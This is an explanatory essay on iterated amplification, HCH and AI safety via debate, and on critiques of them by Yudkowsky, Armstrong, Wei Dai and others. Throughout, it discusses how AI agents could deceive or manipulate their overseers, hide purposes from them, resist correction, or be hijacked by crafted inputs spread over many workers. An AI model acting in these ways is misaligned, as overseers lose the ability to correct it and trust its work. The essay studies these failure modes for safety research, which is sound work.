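# Critiques of iterated amplification and debate, and how the research program changed

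## What were amplification, HCH and debate meant to do?

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided, a problem called scalable oversight. Paul Christiano devised amplification and developed it at OpenAI, where his colleague Geoffrey Irving came up with debate while their group was trying to understand amplification better. Both proposals drew objections, some from outside critics such as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and some from the researchers testing them. By 2021 Christiano was setting up his own research organisation and his approach was changing. Other researchers continued to work on debate.

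Both proposals address a problem with the training signal, the scores or examples of good work that a machine-learning system learns from. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can supply it when the goal is to win at Go. For labelling images or driving well, a person can supply it by demonstrating the task or rating attempts. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can perform them well enough to set an example, or take in enough of the situation to grade an attempt. Developers could in principle wait for results, but each new piece of evidence about a transit system takes about ten years to arrive. They therefore tend to train on a proxy such as user satisfaction,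 and a capable agent that strongly optimizes for the proxy may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

### The amplification loop

Christiano's answer was to make the supervisor more capable as the system it supervised became more capable. Ajeya Cotra described the scheme in a widely used summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, and the title's initials, IDA, became its usual short name.

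1. A human, H, trains a first agent, A[0], by a cautious method such as imitation.
2. H answers harder questions with the help of many copies of A[0]. The combined system is Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slower and costlier than A[0] alone, and its answers are better.
3. Training produces a new agent that reproduces the combined system's answers quickly: A[1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[0])).
4. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], and the cycle repeats: A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

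In the amplification step, the human works with copies of the agent. Distillation then compresses this slow team into one fast model. H remains an ordinary person throughout, and only the assistants improve. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simplest version imitative amplification, in which the new model learns to copy the team's output. In other versions, the team scores the new model's behaviour and the model learns to earn a high score.

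Cotra compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times to find better moves than the network would pick alone. The network is then trained to predict the moves the search will choose. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside score, so its only standard for a good answer comes from how the human chooses sub-questions and combines the replies.

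People expected much from the loop because the team that each agent imitates roughly doubles in size every round. Suppose A[0] is equivalent to one person and H uses two copies of the current agent each time. Then A[1] imitates a team of three, A[2] a team of seven, and A[n] a team of 2^(n+1) − 1. After ten rounds, a single model imitates a team of 2,047 people, although each round used only one person and two copies of a model. This assumes each distillation loses nothing, which no real training run achieves.

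### HCH and factored cognition

If the loop ran forever without error, it would approach an ideal that Christiano called HCH, a recursive acronym suggested by Yudkowsky that stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they had the machine. The person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it precisely defines what a person would conclude after vastly more thought, which gives the loop a target. Christiano did not claim to know that practical versions would be as capable as the AI techniques underneath them, or that they would keep reflecting the person's judgement.

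Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked an everyday case in an interview with Filan (2021): where should I go for my holidays? Her sub-questions concerned climate, flights and passports. For an American choosing between Alaska and Bali, a second level might look like this:

- Where should I go for my holidays?
  - Which place has the climate I like?
    - What is Alaska like in February?
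    - What is Bali like in February?
  - What would the flights cost?
    - What is the fare to Alaska?
    - What is the fare to Bali?
  - Would my passport be ready in time?
    - Which of the two places requires one?
    - How long does a new passport take?
    - Is there a faster service?

The copy who looks up the fare to Bali does not need to know why anyone wants it. The copy with the passport question receives three replies (only Bali requires one, the ordinary service is too slow, the fast service takes two weeks) and passes up a single answer, "yes, for an extra fee." The person at the top reads three short answers and chooses a destination. In the amplification loop, A[0] would learn to answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, A[1] would learn to answer the passport question directly by imitating a person who can consult A[0], and A[2] would learn to name the destination.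 The tree is a temporary structure used for training, and the finished model may reach its answer in a quite different way.

The hypothesis of factored cognition is that many small, separate pieces of human-understandable reasoning can add up to the solution of a hard problem, even one that no individual could solve. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that studied the hypothesis, presents it as a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but works so fast that you get its reply immediately. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, the two levels of delegation involve 10,101 people, including you, and about 2,500 hours of work. How useful that work is depends on the question. If the subject is a branch of physics that you have never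 studied, no copy has time to learn it, so the team as a whole would have to understand it even though no member did. Researchers later tested how far people can get this way, with mixed expectations from the start.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in place of a tree of helpers. Two agents, usually copies of one model, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning. A second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts so that people don't have to read every debate. After training, the debate is unnecessary because the agents' opening answers are the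 output.

The same holiday question shows how the game is supposed to work. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists every consideration, and if Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer. Amplification has to fill in its whole tree, whereas a debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. The hope is that if a strong opponent could attack any branch and still fails to find a bad one, the whole tree is probably sound.

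Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true is an empirical question, and listed ways it could fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Training might also go in circles, with agents that become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to agents that lie. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether the claim holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better at persuasion than the judges are.

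### The analogy with complexity theory

The more ambitious case for debate came from computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems take to solve. The class P contains the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, people can check a completed sudoku even if they couldn't solve it. PSPACE contains the questions an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger, though this hasn't been proved.

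Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and asked what it could decide with different kinds of help. A judge working alone can decide questions in P. If one agent may present evidence, the judge can decide questions in NP. This resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where the system may be cleverer than the rater but the rater must be able to check the result. Adding an opponent lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE, provided both agents play perfectly and the number of moves is polynomial. This works because any PSPACE question can be written as a game: "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every reply..., the judge says yes?" Alice supplies the moves that are supposed to exist, and Bob supplies the replies. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

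Their example was counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^40 (a little over a trillion) and how many of them are below 2^39, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after forty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can tell who lied by adding, subtracting and testing that one number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false half to name.

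Amplification has a similar limit in theory, because a computation that calls itself to polynomial depth can also solve problems up to PSPACE. Debate needs less depth in some cases. If a person can compare two holiday destinations at a time, finding the best of 1,024 takes an amplification tree ten levels deep, while a debate needs two moves, one to name a destination and one to name a better one if it exists.

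The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies only, and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem did give them hope that human supervision need not be the limiting factor, but that hope became much weaker once researchers considered debaters who cannot find every flaw.

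### The first experiments

Neither 2018 paper tested its proposal on the problem that motivated it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the amplification paper, described the idea as in its very early stages and the tests as toy problems.

Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the shuffle. The others involved chains of variable assignments, sums over patterns, shortest paths in a graph, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to. A short hand-written program played the part of the human. It could look up the result of one shuffle and split longer problems in half. To find an item's place after 20 shuffles, it would ask where the item is after 10, then where the item in that position goes after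 10 more. The learning agent answered these questions, at first randomly. Initially, the program got only the easiest questions right, because it could answer them without the agent. The agent then learned to answer those, which let the program answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeated with increasingly hard questions.

The agent learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast as a comparison model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Each training question took the agent roughly twice as much computation. These results support the claim that the loop can be stable and practical to compute when the splitting works. As the paper states explicitly, they do not test factored cognition, because every puzzle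 came with a known way to split it and no person took part.

The debate experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time and could not lie about its value. The judge saw only the pixels they revealed. When both debaters had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

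Those are the figures people usually repeat, but they somewhat overstate how much debate helps. The judge working alone had to choose among ten digits, whereas in the committed game it only had to say which of two claims fitted better (although the liar could pick the most promising of nine lies). *AI safety via debate* also contains a version without commitment, in which the judge chooses among all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The honest debater won 74.4% of those games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This comparison is fairer and still shows a clear gain over random pixels. The difference between the two versions also shows how much the honest debater gains when the liar cannot change its claim midway.

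The debaters in this experiment chose pixels using a search that could query the judge thousands of times per move, not a trained policy. The result therefore reflects close to ideal play and doesn't show whether agents would learn to play that way through training. The team also played a version among themselves, arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each person able to reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they ran no formal trial.

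### What the proposals promised

Behind the details, amplification and debate made three promises, and nearly every later objection attacks one of them.

One assumption was that alignment survives each step of amplification and distillation. The argument resembles a proof by induction. If A[n] is trying to help H, then H working with many copies of A[n] should also be trying to help, and so should A[n+1] if distillation adds no new motives. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, argues that the overseer should also stay in control because the new agent is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified team that trains it. The team can therefore run random, in-depth audits of the agent and heavily penalise anything subversive. The FAQ still lists whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question. Debate has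 no comparable chain of overseers. It needs honesty to be the winning strategy and training to come close enough to that strategy in practice.

The methods were also meant to be competitive. A safe method is competitive if it costs little more, and performs little worse, than the unsafe method it replaces. Christiano insisted on this because developers racing one another will not accept a large disadvantage. Cotra thought an IDA agent would cost a normal amount to run, since the end product is just another trained model, but she left open how much it would cost to train. For debate, Irving and colleagues hoped that the trained agents would be about as strong as agents trained without safety measures, but they conceded that an agent might need more capacity to defend an answer than to know it.

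The most demanding promise was that the overseer could learn whatever the model knows. Barnes told Filan that this was Christiano's simplified statement of what an alignment technique should achieve. If people can draw out everything a model knows, they can ask it whether it is deceiving them, and they can use any knowledge it might have used against them. She was less sure that the condition was necessary. Amplification was meant to satisfy it through informed oversight, which means giving the overseer enough insight into a model's reasoning to see why it chose an action. The FAQ describes this as a major unsolved problem and Christiano's main focus at the time. Debate was meant to satisfy the condition by having two copies of a model argue against each other. If one copy recommends a plan because the plan would bring it power, the other can recognise that reason and has an incentive to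 reveal it. Barnes already knew of a kind of knowledge that did not suit this approach well. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the training data, and a judge would have to go back through the data to check that.

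## Does a system built from aligned parts stay aligned?

The inductive argument for iterated amplification works only if a team of well-meaning members is well-meaning as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that it would be, and wrote down his reasons on 16 March 2018. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published them in May with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018).

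Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal, but his general complaint was that it left too many variables open. Whenever Christiano fixed one to answer an objection, another difficulty seemed to get worse, and Yudkowsky could see no single set of choices under which the whole scheme worked. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them. He did not see why they should make the problem as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he thought rival approaches would face most of them too.

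### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English and sits in a room following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The rules produce replies that read like fluent Chinese. Searle concluded that the room does not understand Chinese, because nothing inside it does. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, since a whole can have a property that its parts lack. If the room can understand Chinese when the person inside does not, the person has no way to influence what the room says in Chinese, such as what it orders at a restaurant. It would be a similar mistake to infer that a team is aligned because its members are, since a whole can also lack a property that its parts have.

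Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to describe what a large amplified team would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but not unfair. Yudkowsky argued that people can apply their good intentions only to things they understand. Good people could operate the parts of a computer by hand without their goodness affecting the program it runs. Letting them change a symbol when they see fit would not help, because they would not know which changes prevent harm.

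His test case was the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error. Simple methods choose each step using only the slope of the error. An algorithm can take better steps if it also uses the curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the parameters change. But for a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures (the Hessian) has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids building this table by calculating only how the slope changes along the directions it needs.

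Yudkowsky's workers start out knowing only concrete arithmetic. They are bright enough to understand algebra by evening, but each stops running after one day. The one-day limit came from Christiano's own plan, because training needs many examples of human work and month-long examples would cost too much. Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization was already slightly obsolete. He chose it because no everyday idea explains it well enough to build with it, whereas a worker can grasp a second derivative through an everyday idea like acceleration.

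Either some worker comes to understand the method, which seems out of reach in a day, or the workers carry out a larger computation that understands it for them. In the second case, their good character does not carry over to that computation. Yudkowsky also considered the case where the organisation becomes capable by searching for whatever output the workers rate most highly. If the search is much smarter than the workers, he would expect it to find outputs that manipulate them into giving high ratings.

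### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote. He attributed it to specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select for something other than what people want. He aimed to start with weak agents that had no such pressures, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat.

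That corrects the argument Yudkowsky attacked and supplies the kind of narrower assumption he had asked for, but it does not show that the assumption is true. Christiano conceded that aligned workers can still together carry out harmful optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. One commenter on the exchange took him to be claiming that he had already removed the pressure towards misalignment, and called this self-delusion. Christiano answered that removing it was the goal. He listed three sources of pressure that worried him: deliberate optimization by the human workers to keep up with competitors, ideas that spread through the organisation because they are good at spreading, and harmful planning that a person's behaviour might contain in some situations.

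He treated the rest of the dispute as an empirical question about how far people can break up intellectual work, and thought the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he suggested looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Such experiments can show whether many short contributions add up to a competent answer. They are less informative about safety, because a team could solve the problem through the kind of blind computation that Yudkowsky feared.

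Another commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* tried to say where that danger begins. A scientist with a week can absorb what earlier scientists distilled and then add to it, so 100,000 scientists working for a week each might replace one who works for a year. With ten minutes each, nobody could absorb the relevant knowledge, and the workers would become "human transistors" in a machine none of them understood. Christiano replied that the workers need not understand everything the machine did. He argued that a harmful process would have to think about how to subvert the system, and that people could check for such thoughts if they could break down the task of understanding them, so his defence against badly decomposed work also relies on decomposition.

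Yudkowsky also thought it mattered that amplification, unlike AlphaGo Zero, has no outside score. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A second network learns to predict the first one's internal state after 100 steps and starts from there, and a third learns to predict the state after another 200. If the original network stops improving at some point, its successors will settle on the moves it would finally choose, with no score to correct them if those moves are poor. Amplification can therefore get no further than the original reasoner would with unlimited time.

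Christiano accepted this but did not think it a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with only a short time to think, to eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that of a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, but not of workers of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day. He doubted that such workers would ever invent the wheel, though neither man had evidence about that case.

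### X and only X

Distillation raises a separate problem, because the new model only has to match the team's work in the ways that training measures. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily test one by running it on scrambled cubes and rewarding short solutions. But a program that also used the computer's memory in a pattern that made the hardware transmit mobile-phone signals would earn the same score. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can measure whether a program does X, here solving the cube, but he knew of no simple way to score whether it was optimized for X alone, with no hidden purpose Y.

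Yudkowsky was excited by Christiano's proposal because exact imitation would avoid the problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person produces work with the same properties as the person's own, so it contains a hidden Y only if the person would have put one there. But exact imitation would take a great deal of resources, and Yudkowsky wanted to know how much protection an inexact copy would keep. That depends on the kind of error. If the copy behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, and the developers knew this for certain, the protection would be fairly good. If its outputs were merely numerically close to his, a clever adversary could fit something harmful into the small differences. And if the only guarantee was that a human could not tell the copy from the original, the copy could contain any harmful feature that humans fail to notice.

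Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought it implausible and was not relying on it. His solution had two parts:

- **Informed oversight.** A smarter overseer would use its insight into the agent's reasoning to notice harmful side effects. One way to provide the insight is to let the agent share its internal parameters with a second model that generates explanations.
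- **Techniques for worst-case performance.** Developers look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or prove that there are none, or come to understand its internals well enough to see why it will not.

An informed overseer would ask why the Rubik's Cube program uses memory in such an odd pattern, and would have access to the reasoning that produced the pattern. The worst-case techniques deal with a program that transmits only rarely, perhaps on a certain date, so that ordinary testing never catches it.

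The reply removes the reliance on perfect copying, but both parts of it were open research problems. Christiano described them as hard, and as problems to solve on top of assuming that amplification works at all. He said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed. The parts also depend on each other, because the smarter overseer is supposed to come from earlier rounds of amplification and is trustworthy only if those rounds went well.

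Christiano was optimistic because he expected the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees to be small at each round. Before anyone trains an extremely intelligent system, there will be a slightly less intelligent one to help supervise the training. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments usually assumed a huge gap. A small gap makes the overseer's job easier, but it does not guarantee that the overseer can spot a well-hidden Y.

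### Whether the induction holds

Earlier that March, Christiano had published *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which invited people to argue that his approach was doomed. He listed several possible dealbreakers, including that amplification might magnify some kinds of error and that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification worked well. The entrants made these worries more specific.

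Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that "preserving alignment" was not a well-defined idea, because nearly every system is aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can only sort messages, but it would need a much better understanding of human interests if it could decide who sends them. Suppose agent A[n] performs tasks T[n] and has options P[n]. A training process could plausibly ensure that A[n+1] stays aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But developers build A[n+1] for harder tasks, T[n+1], with more options, P[n+1]. Alignment in the old conditions does not imply alignment in the new ones, so the inductive step is missing.

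Giving each assistant a narrow job does not obviously avoid this problem. Armstrong asked whether an AI driving someone to an important meeting may run over a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. More generally, it depends on the context that breaking up the task was supposed to let the assistant ignore.

Armstrong also showed how a harmful selection pressure could arise unintentionally. Suppose the human, H, asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, each with a different random seed, and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to reach a plan H likes as quickly as possible. After a few more rounds, the agents could be very good at persuading H, whether or not their plans are good, and H would be relying on those same agents to detect the problem. Armstrong expected that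 someone could fix this flaw, but he did not think it was acceptable to build something so powerful by fixing flaws until nobody could find another. He wanted a principled reason to expect that none remained. The example fits Christiano's framework well because it identifies a specific optimization pressure that an ordinary working habit introduces.

Other entrants pointed out that even tiny faults would have many chances to spread. If each round had an independent 1% chance of letting a dangerous fault through, the chance of at least one in fifty rounds would be about 39%. The usual remedy is to run several copies of an agent and let them vote, which removes mistakes that other copies can recognise. In an essay submitted to the prize thread, a user named lucarade granted that voting would work and that Christiano would solve informed oversight, but argued that errors too subtle for an aligned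 agent to notice would still get through. Each round would put these errors into thousands of copies, where they would reappear in different forms, and the agents would drift from the original intention as if on a random walk.

Christiano rejected one version of this argument. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* pictured each agent handing difficult questions down to a weaker predecessor that was even less prepared for them. Christiano explained that amplification breaks a difficult question into simpler ones and does not rely on weaker agents. But he agreed that as agents become more capable, they meet questions unlike those in their training, so developers need a guarantee about situations they cannot yet sample from. He thought this problem was easier than the whole alignment problem, but that it "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

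The same difficulty is worse in extreme situations. Another commenter observed that powerful AI is itself an extreme situation, and that it is hard to test how an early agent would behave in one. Two goals may lead to the same actions in ordinary life but very different actions when an agent has enormous power, so even the first round of training could produce an agent with the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Christiano answered that he only needed the agent to remain corrigible, not to make excellent decisions in strange circumstances. This required corrigibility to be a coherent property that is easy enough to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also required the worst-case techniques to prevent catastrophic failures, and he was even less confident of that.

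### A machine made of safe workers

A prize-winning comment by the user eric_langlois concerned deliberate attacks. A sufficiently clever message might persuade a worker to do almost anything. Christiano hoped to limit this danger by showing each worker a piece of the input too small to contain an effective attack. He called this security amplification.

According to the comment, protecting each worker does not protect the organisation. Workers who pass short messages can form a Turing-complete system, which can run any program given enough time and memory. For instance, one message could store a program's data while another tracks the current position in it. An attacker could then send an input that makes the organisation run the attacker's program, even though each worker sees only a harmless fragment and responds to it sensibly.

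Return-oriented programming is a close parallel from computer security. An attacker who cannot insert new code into a program may still be able to control the order in which it runs pieces of its existing code, and those pieces are often enough to compute anything. Systems also tend to become Turing complete by accident, so an organisation flexible enough to answer general questions probably would too.

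This is the most precise form of the composition objection, because it describes how a system could do something that none of its parts would choose to do. It shows that attacks could exist, but not that they are common or easy to find. The comment also credited William Saunders with the point that workers who see only fragments are badly placed to notice an attack spread over many fragments, which makes it harder to rely on the organisation to catch such inputs. Tighter restrictions could therefore make each worker safer but the whole system more vulnerable. Christiano awarded the comment a prize for showing why security amplification was likely to be harder than people might think.

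### Corrigibility as the property to preserve

Christiano replied to several of these objections that the agents did not need to inherit a complete and accurate set of human values, only corrigibility, the disposition to help their overseers understand and correct them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular critic of the approach, roughly defined corrigibility in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". A corrigible agent that misunderstood what its user wanted would still let the user correct it, whereas an agent with slightly wrong values might resist correction to protect those values.

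Dai asked about an AI that, when told to make money, undetectably hacks a bank because it does not realise that its user would object. Christiano classified this as incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the theft because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. By this distinction, an imperfect copy could be acceptable, since an agent may be wrong about many things as long as it does not interfere with correction. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would have a "basin of attraction", so that an agent that started close enough to corrigible would help its overseers bring it closer, and small errors would shrink over the rounds rather than grow as other people expected. He presented this as something to investigate, and planned to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, work out whether such a basin exists and in what sense, and make the agents competent enough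 to be inside it.

He also expected corrigibility to be comparatively easy to learn. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he compared teaching it to breeding animals for docility, which is much easier than breeding them to care about a complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could use existing methods to breed docile creatures smarter than themselves.

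Dai objected that corrigibility might not survive when a task is divided among many people. A good translator knows far more about language than they can put into words, and uses that knowledge only when reading whole sentences. If a sentence is split among many people, much of that knowledge is lost. Being helpful may work in the same way. To interpret a request well, a person forms a picture of the user, guesses what the words mean, and balances the request against the user's other interests, mostly without being able to explain how. Workers who see only small fragments would take them literally, without that judgement.

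The system could later learn from people outside it what helpfulness means, but Dai thought it would again have to choose between long exchanges, which might manipulate those people, and short ones, which would not convey enough. He therefore saw no safe way for it to learn corrigibility. Christiano replied that the objection mainly concerned whether the agents would be competent enough to reach the basin. The objection, though narrower, still stands because the plan also requires competent agents.

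In the same discussion, Christiano said that "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," and gave an example. Suppose one worker answers the question "What does the user want?" and a second worker uses that answer to decide "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Even if both answer honestly and well, the system now treats a guess about the user's values as certain, and the best way to pursue it may include stopping the user from interfering. Christiano's remedy was to ask what the agent should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for it to check the guess and accept correction. Even a request for the fastest way to make toast would have to ask for a corrigible way, or for the advantages and disadvantages of each method. He acknowledged that he did not know exactly what the overseer would have to do to remain corrigible throughout.

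In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) doubted that corrigibility was simpler than the human values it was meant to replace. He argued that a strong form of it makes no sense unless the AI fully understands those values, and is redundant if it does. An AI can lead people to almost any conclusion by choosing which true things to tell them, so "keeping the user in control" requires some account of which kinds of influence are acceptable. Christiano agreed that nobody had yet precisely defined a useful concept of this kind, if one exists, or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

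Yudkowsky later gave a different reason for pessimism. He thought that the core of corrigibility was probably simpler than human values but very hard to find by training, because deference does not fit with the rest of an intelligent agent's reasoning. He compared it to making a superintelligence believe that 51 is a prime number. Such a mind could exist, but almost everything else it knew about arithmetic would give it reason to drop the belief. Christiano answered that he wanted to train for corrigible behaviour on every possible input, rather than rely on an agent that had learned to defer in some situations to keep deferring in new ones. This approach depends on the worst-case techniques, which he had already identified as unsolved.

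Later work has defined parts of the idea more exactly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or legitimate changes to the goal. This definition is narrower than Christiano's, which also requires the agent to help its overseers understand it. The version of the paper accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 states that existing research had not specified any goals that were both corrigible in Hudson's sense and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. The method rewards the agent based on what it predicts it would earn if it could block changes at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them.

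## Could amplification keep pace with unsafe AI?

A scheme that kept every agent corrigible would still do little good if an unsafe rival were much easier to build. Yudkowsky thought safety would make development harder under any approach, because a careful team has to solve new problems before it can train its system, while a careless team can train on whatever is easy to measure. He guessed that this would plausibly add about two years to development. The second half of his critique was about the specific drawbacks of imitating people.

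### The cost of a good copy

Imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no hidden purposes that the person lacked. But in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* he argued that an exact copy is harder to build than a system that outperforms the original. A program could beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, by playing well in any of many ways, but to be indistinguishable from him to a scholar it would have to make his particular moves, including the weak ones. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could pass for human under any questioning would therefore probably be smarter than any human.

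Rivals could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build an AI capable of exact imitation. Amplification also could not make the imitator safe, because it cannot begin until the imitator exists. Developers would therefore need either another alignment method that already worked or a way to use a superintelligence they did not trust. To use an untrusted superintelligence, they would have to isolate it so strictly that it could not even choose which questions to ask the people it was learning from.

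A less capable imitator would be less dangerous, but its copies would be inexact, and some errors remove the protection that imitation offers. Yudkowsky saw little room between an imitator too weak to be accurate and one strong enough to be dangerous. He considered an AI that only had to imitate people with an IQ of 90 for one day, well enough that the copies stayed decent inside a strange bureaucracy. He thought even this AI would be clever enough to deceive its developers, and amplification would then require it to imitate whole teams.

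Christiano did not expect his copies to be exact. He thought they could "mess up all over the place" as long as they did no harmful optimization. Their mistakes would then reduce performance but not safety, and amplification would have to recover the lost performance by combining many copies. Developers would not need a perfect copy, but they would still need a way to train an imperfect one that they can trust.

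### A million predictors

Christiano had once suggested a way to do this to Yudkowsky, who described it as follows:

1. Train a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one has no goal except to predict faithfully.
2. Compare their predictions and look for cases where they disagree.
3. In those cases, pause the system, find out what a real person does, and discard the predictors that got it wrong.

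A dishonest predictor might behave well for years, but as soon as it gave a bad answer, that answer would differ from the honest predictor's and trigger a test. The drawback is that developers would have to run a million models to get the work of one.

Yudkowsky thought the tests would also require an enormous amount of human work. Suppose the amplified team sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor must then move a millionth of its probability from real messages to false ones. Each message a person actually writes is therefore about 1.000001 times as likely under the honest predictor as under the dishonest one. These ratios multiply, so a million human-written messages favour the honest predictor by a factor of about 2.7 (e), and seven million by e^7, or roughly 1,000 to 1.

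But with a million predictors, some will do well by luck. If each one bets everything on ten coin flips, about a thousand of them will guess every flip correctly and gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage. Overcoming that lead takes another seven million samples, for a total of 14 million. Each sample is one person thinking for a day, so this is about 38,000 years of human thought. Yudkowsky suspected that each bad predictor would require that many samples, in which case removing a million of them would take 14 trillion days.

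He was unsure of this estimate. It assumes that someone can compare the predictors' probabilities for every possible message, which no real computer could do. In a note added a few minutes later, he said he might have found a method that needed fewer samples, though it would not work for imperfect copies. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of samples per bad predictor could stay constant as the problem grows. At ten samples each, removing a million bad predictors would take ten million days, less than Yudkowsky's figure for removing one. Christiano gave no derivation. He called it a tricky mathematical problem and was not very worried about it.

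Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on how much slowdown would be acceptable in a safe method. Yudkowsky wanted something "more like 20-1 slowdown than 1,000,000-1", because he did not believe any project could get a million-fold lead over its rivals without extraordinarily competent and trustworthy governments behind it. He also wanted a scheme that needed about a hundred trusted people, not millions. Christiano thought needing a million people would not be fatal, but he was stricter about computational slowdown. He considered a million-fold slowdown unacceptable and even a 10-fold one "almost totally doomed".

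In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, he specified that he wanted the extra cost of safety to grow more slowly than the cost of the unsafe AI, so that it became a negligible share of the total. If the extra cost grew as the square root, for example, making a 100-unit AI safe would add 10 units, and making a 10,000-unit AI safe would add only 100. He would be pessimistic even if the extra cost stayed equal to the cost of the unsafe AI, and he thought the approach would be doomed if it grew faster.

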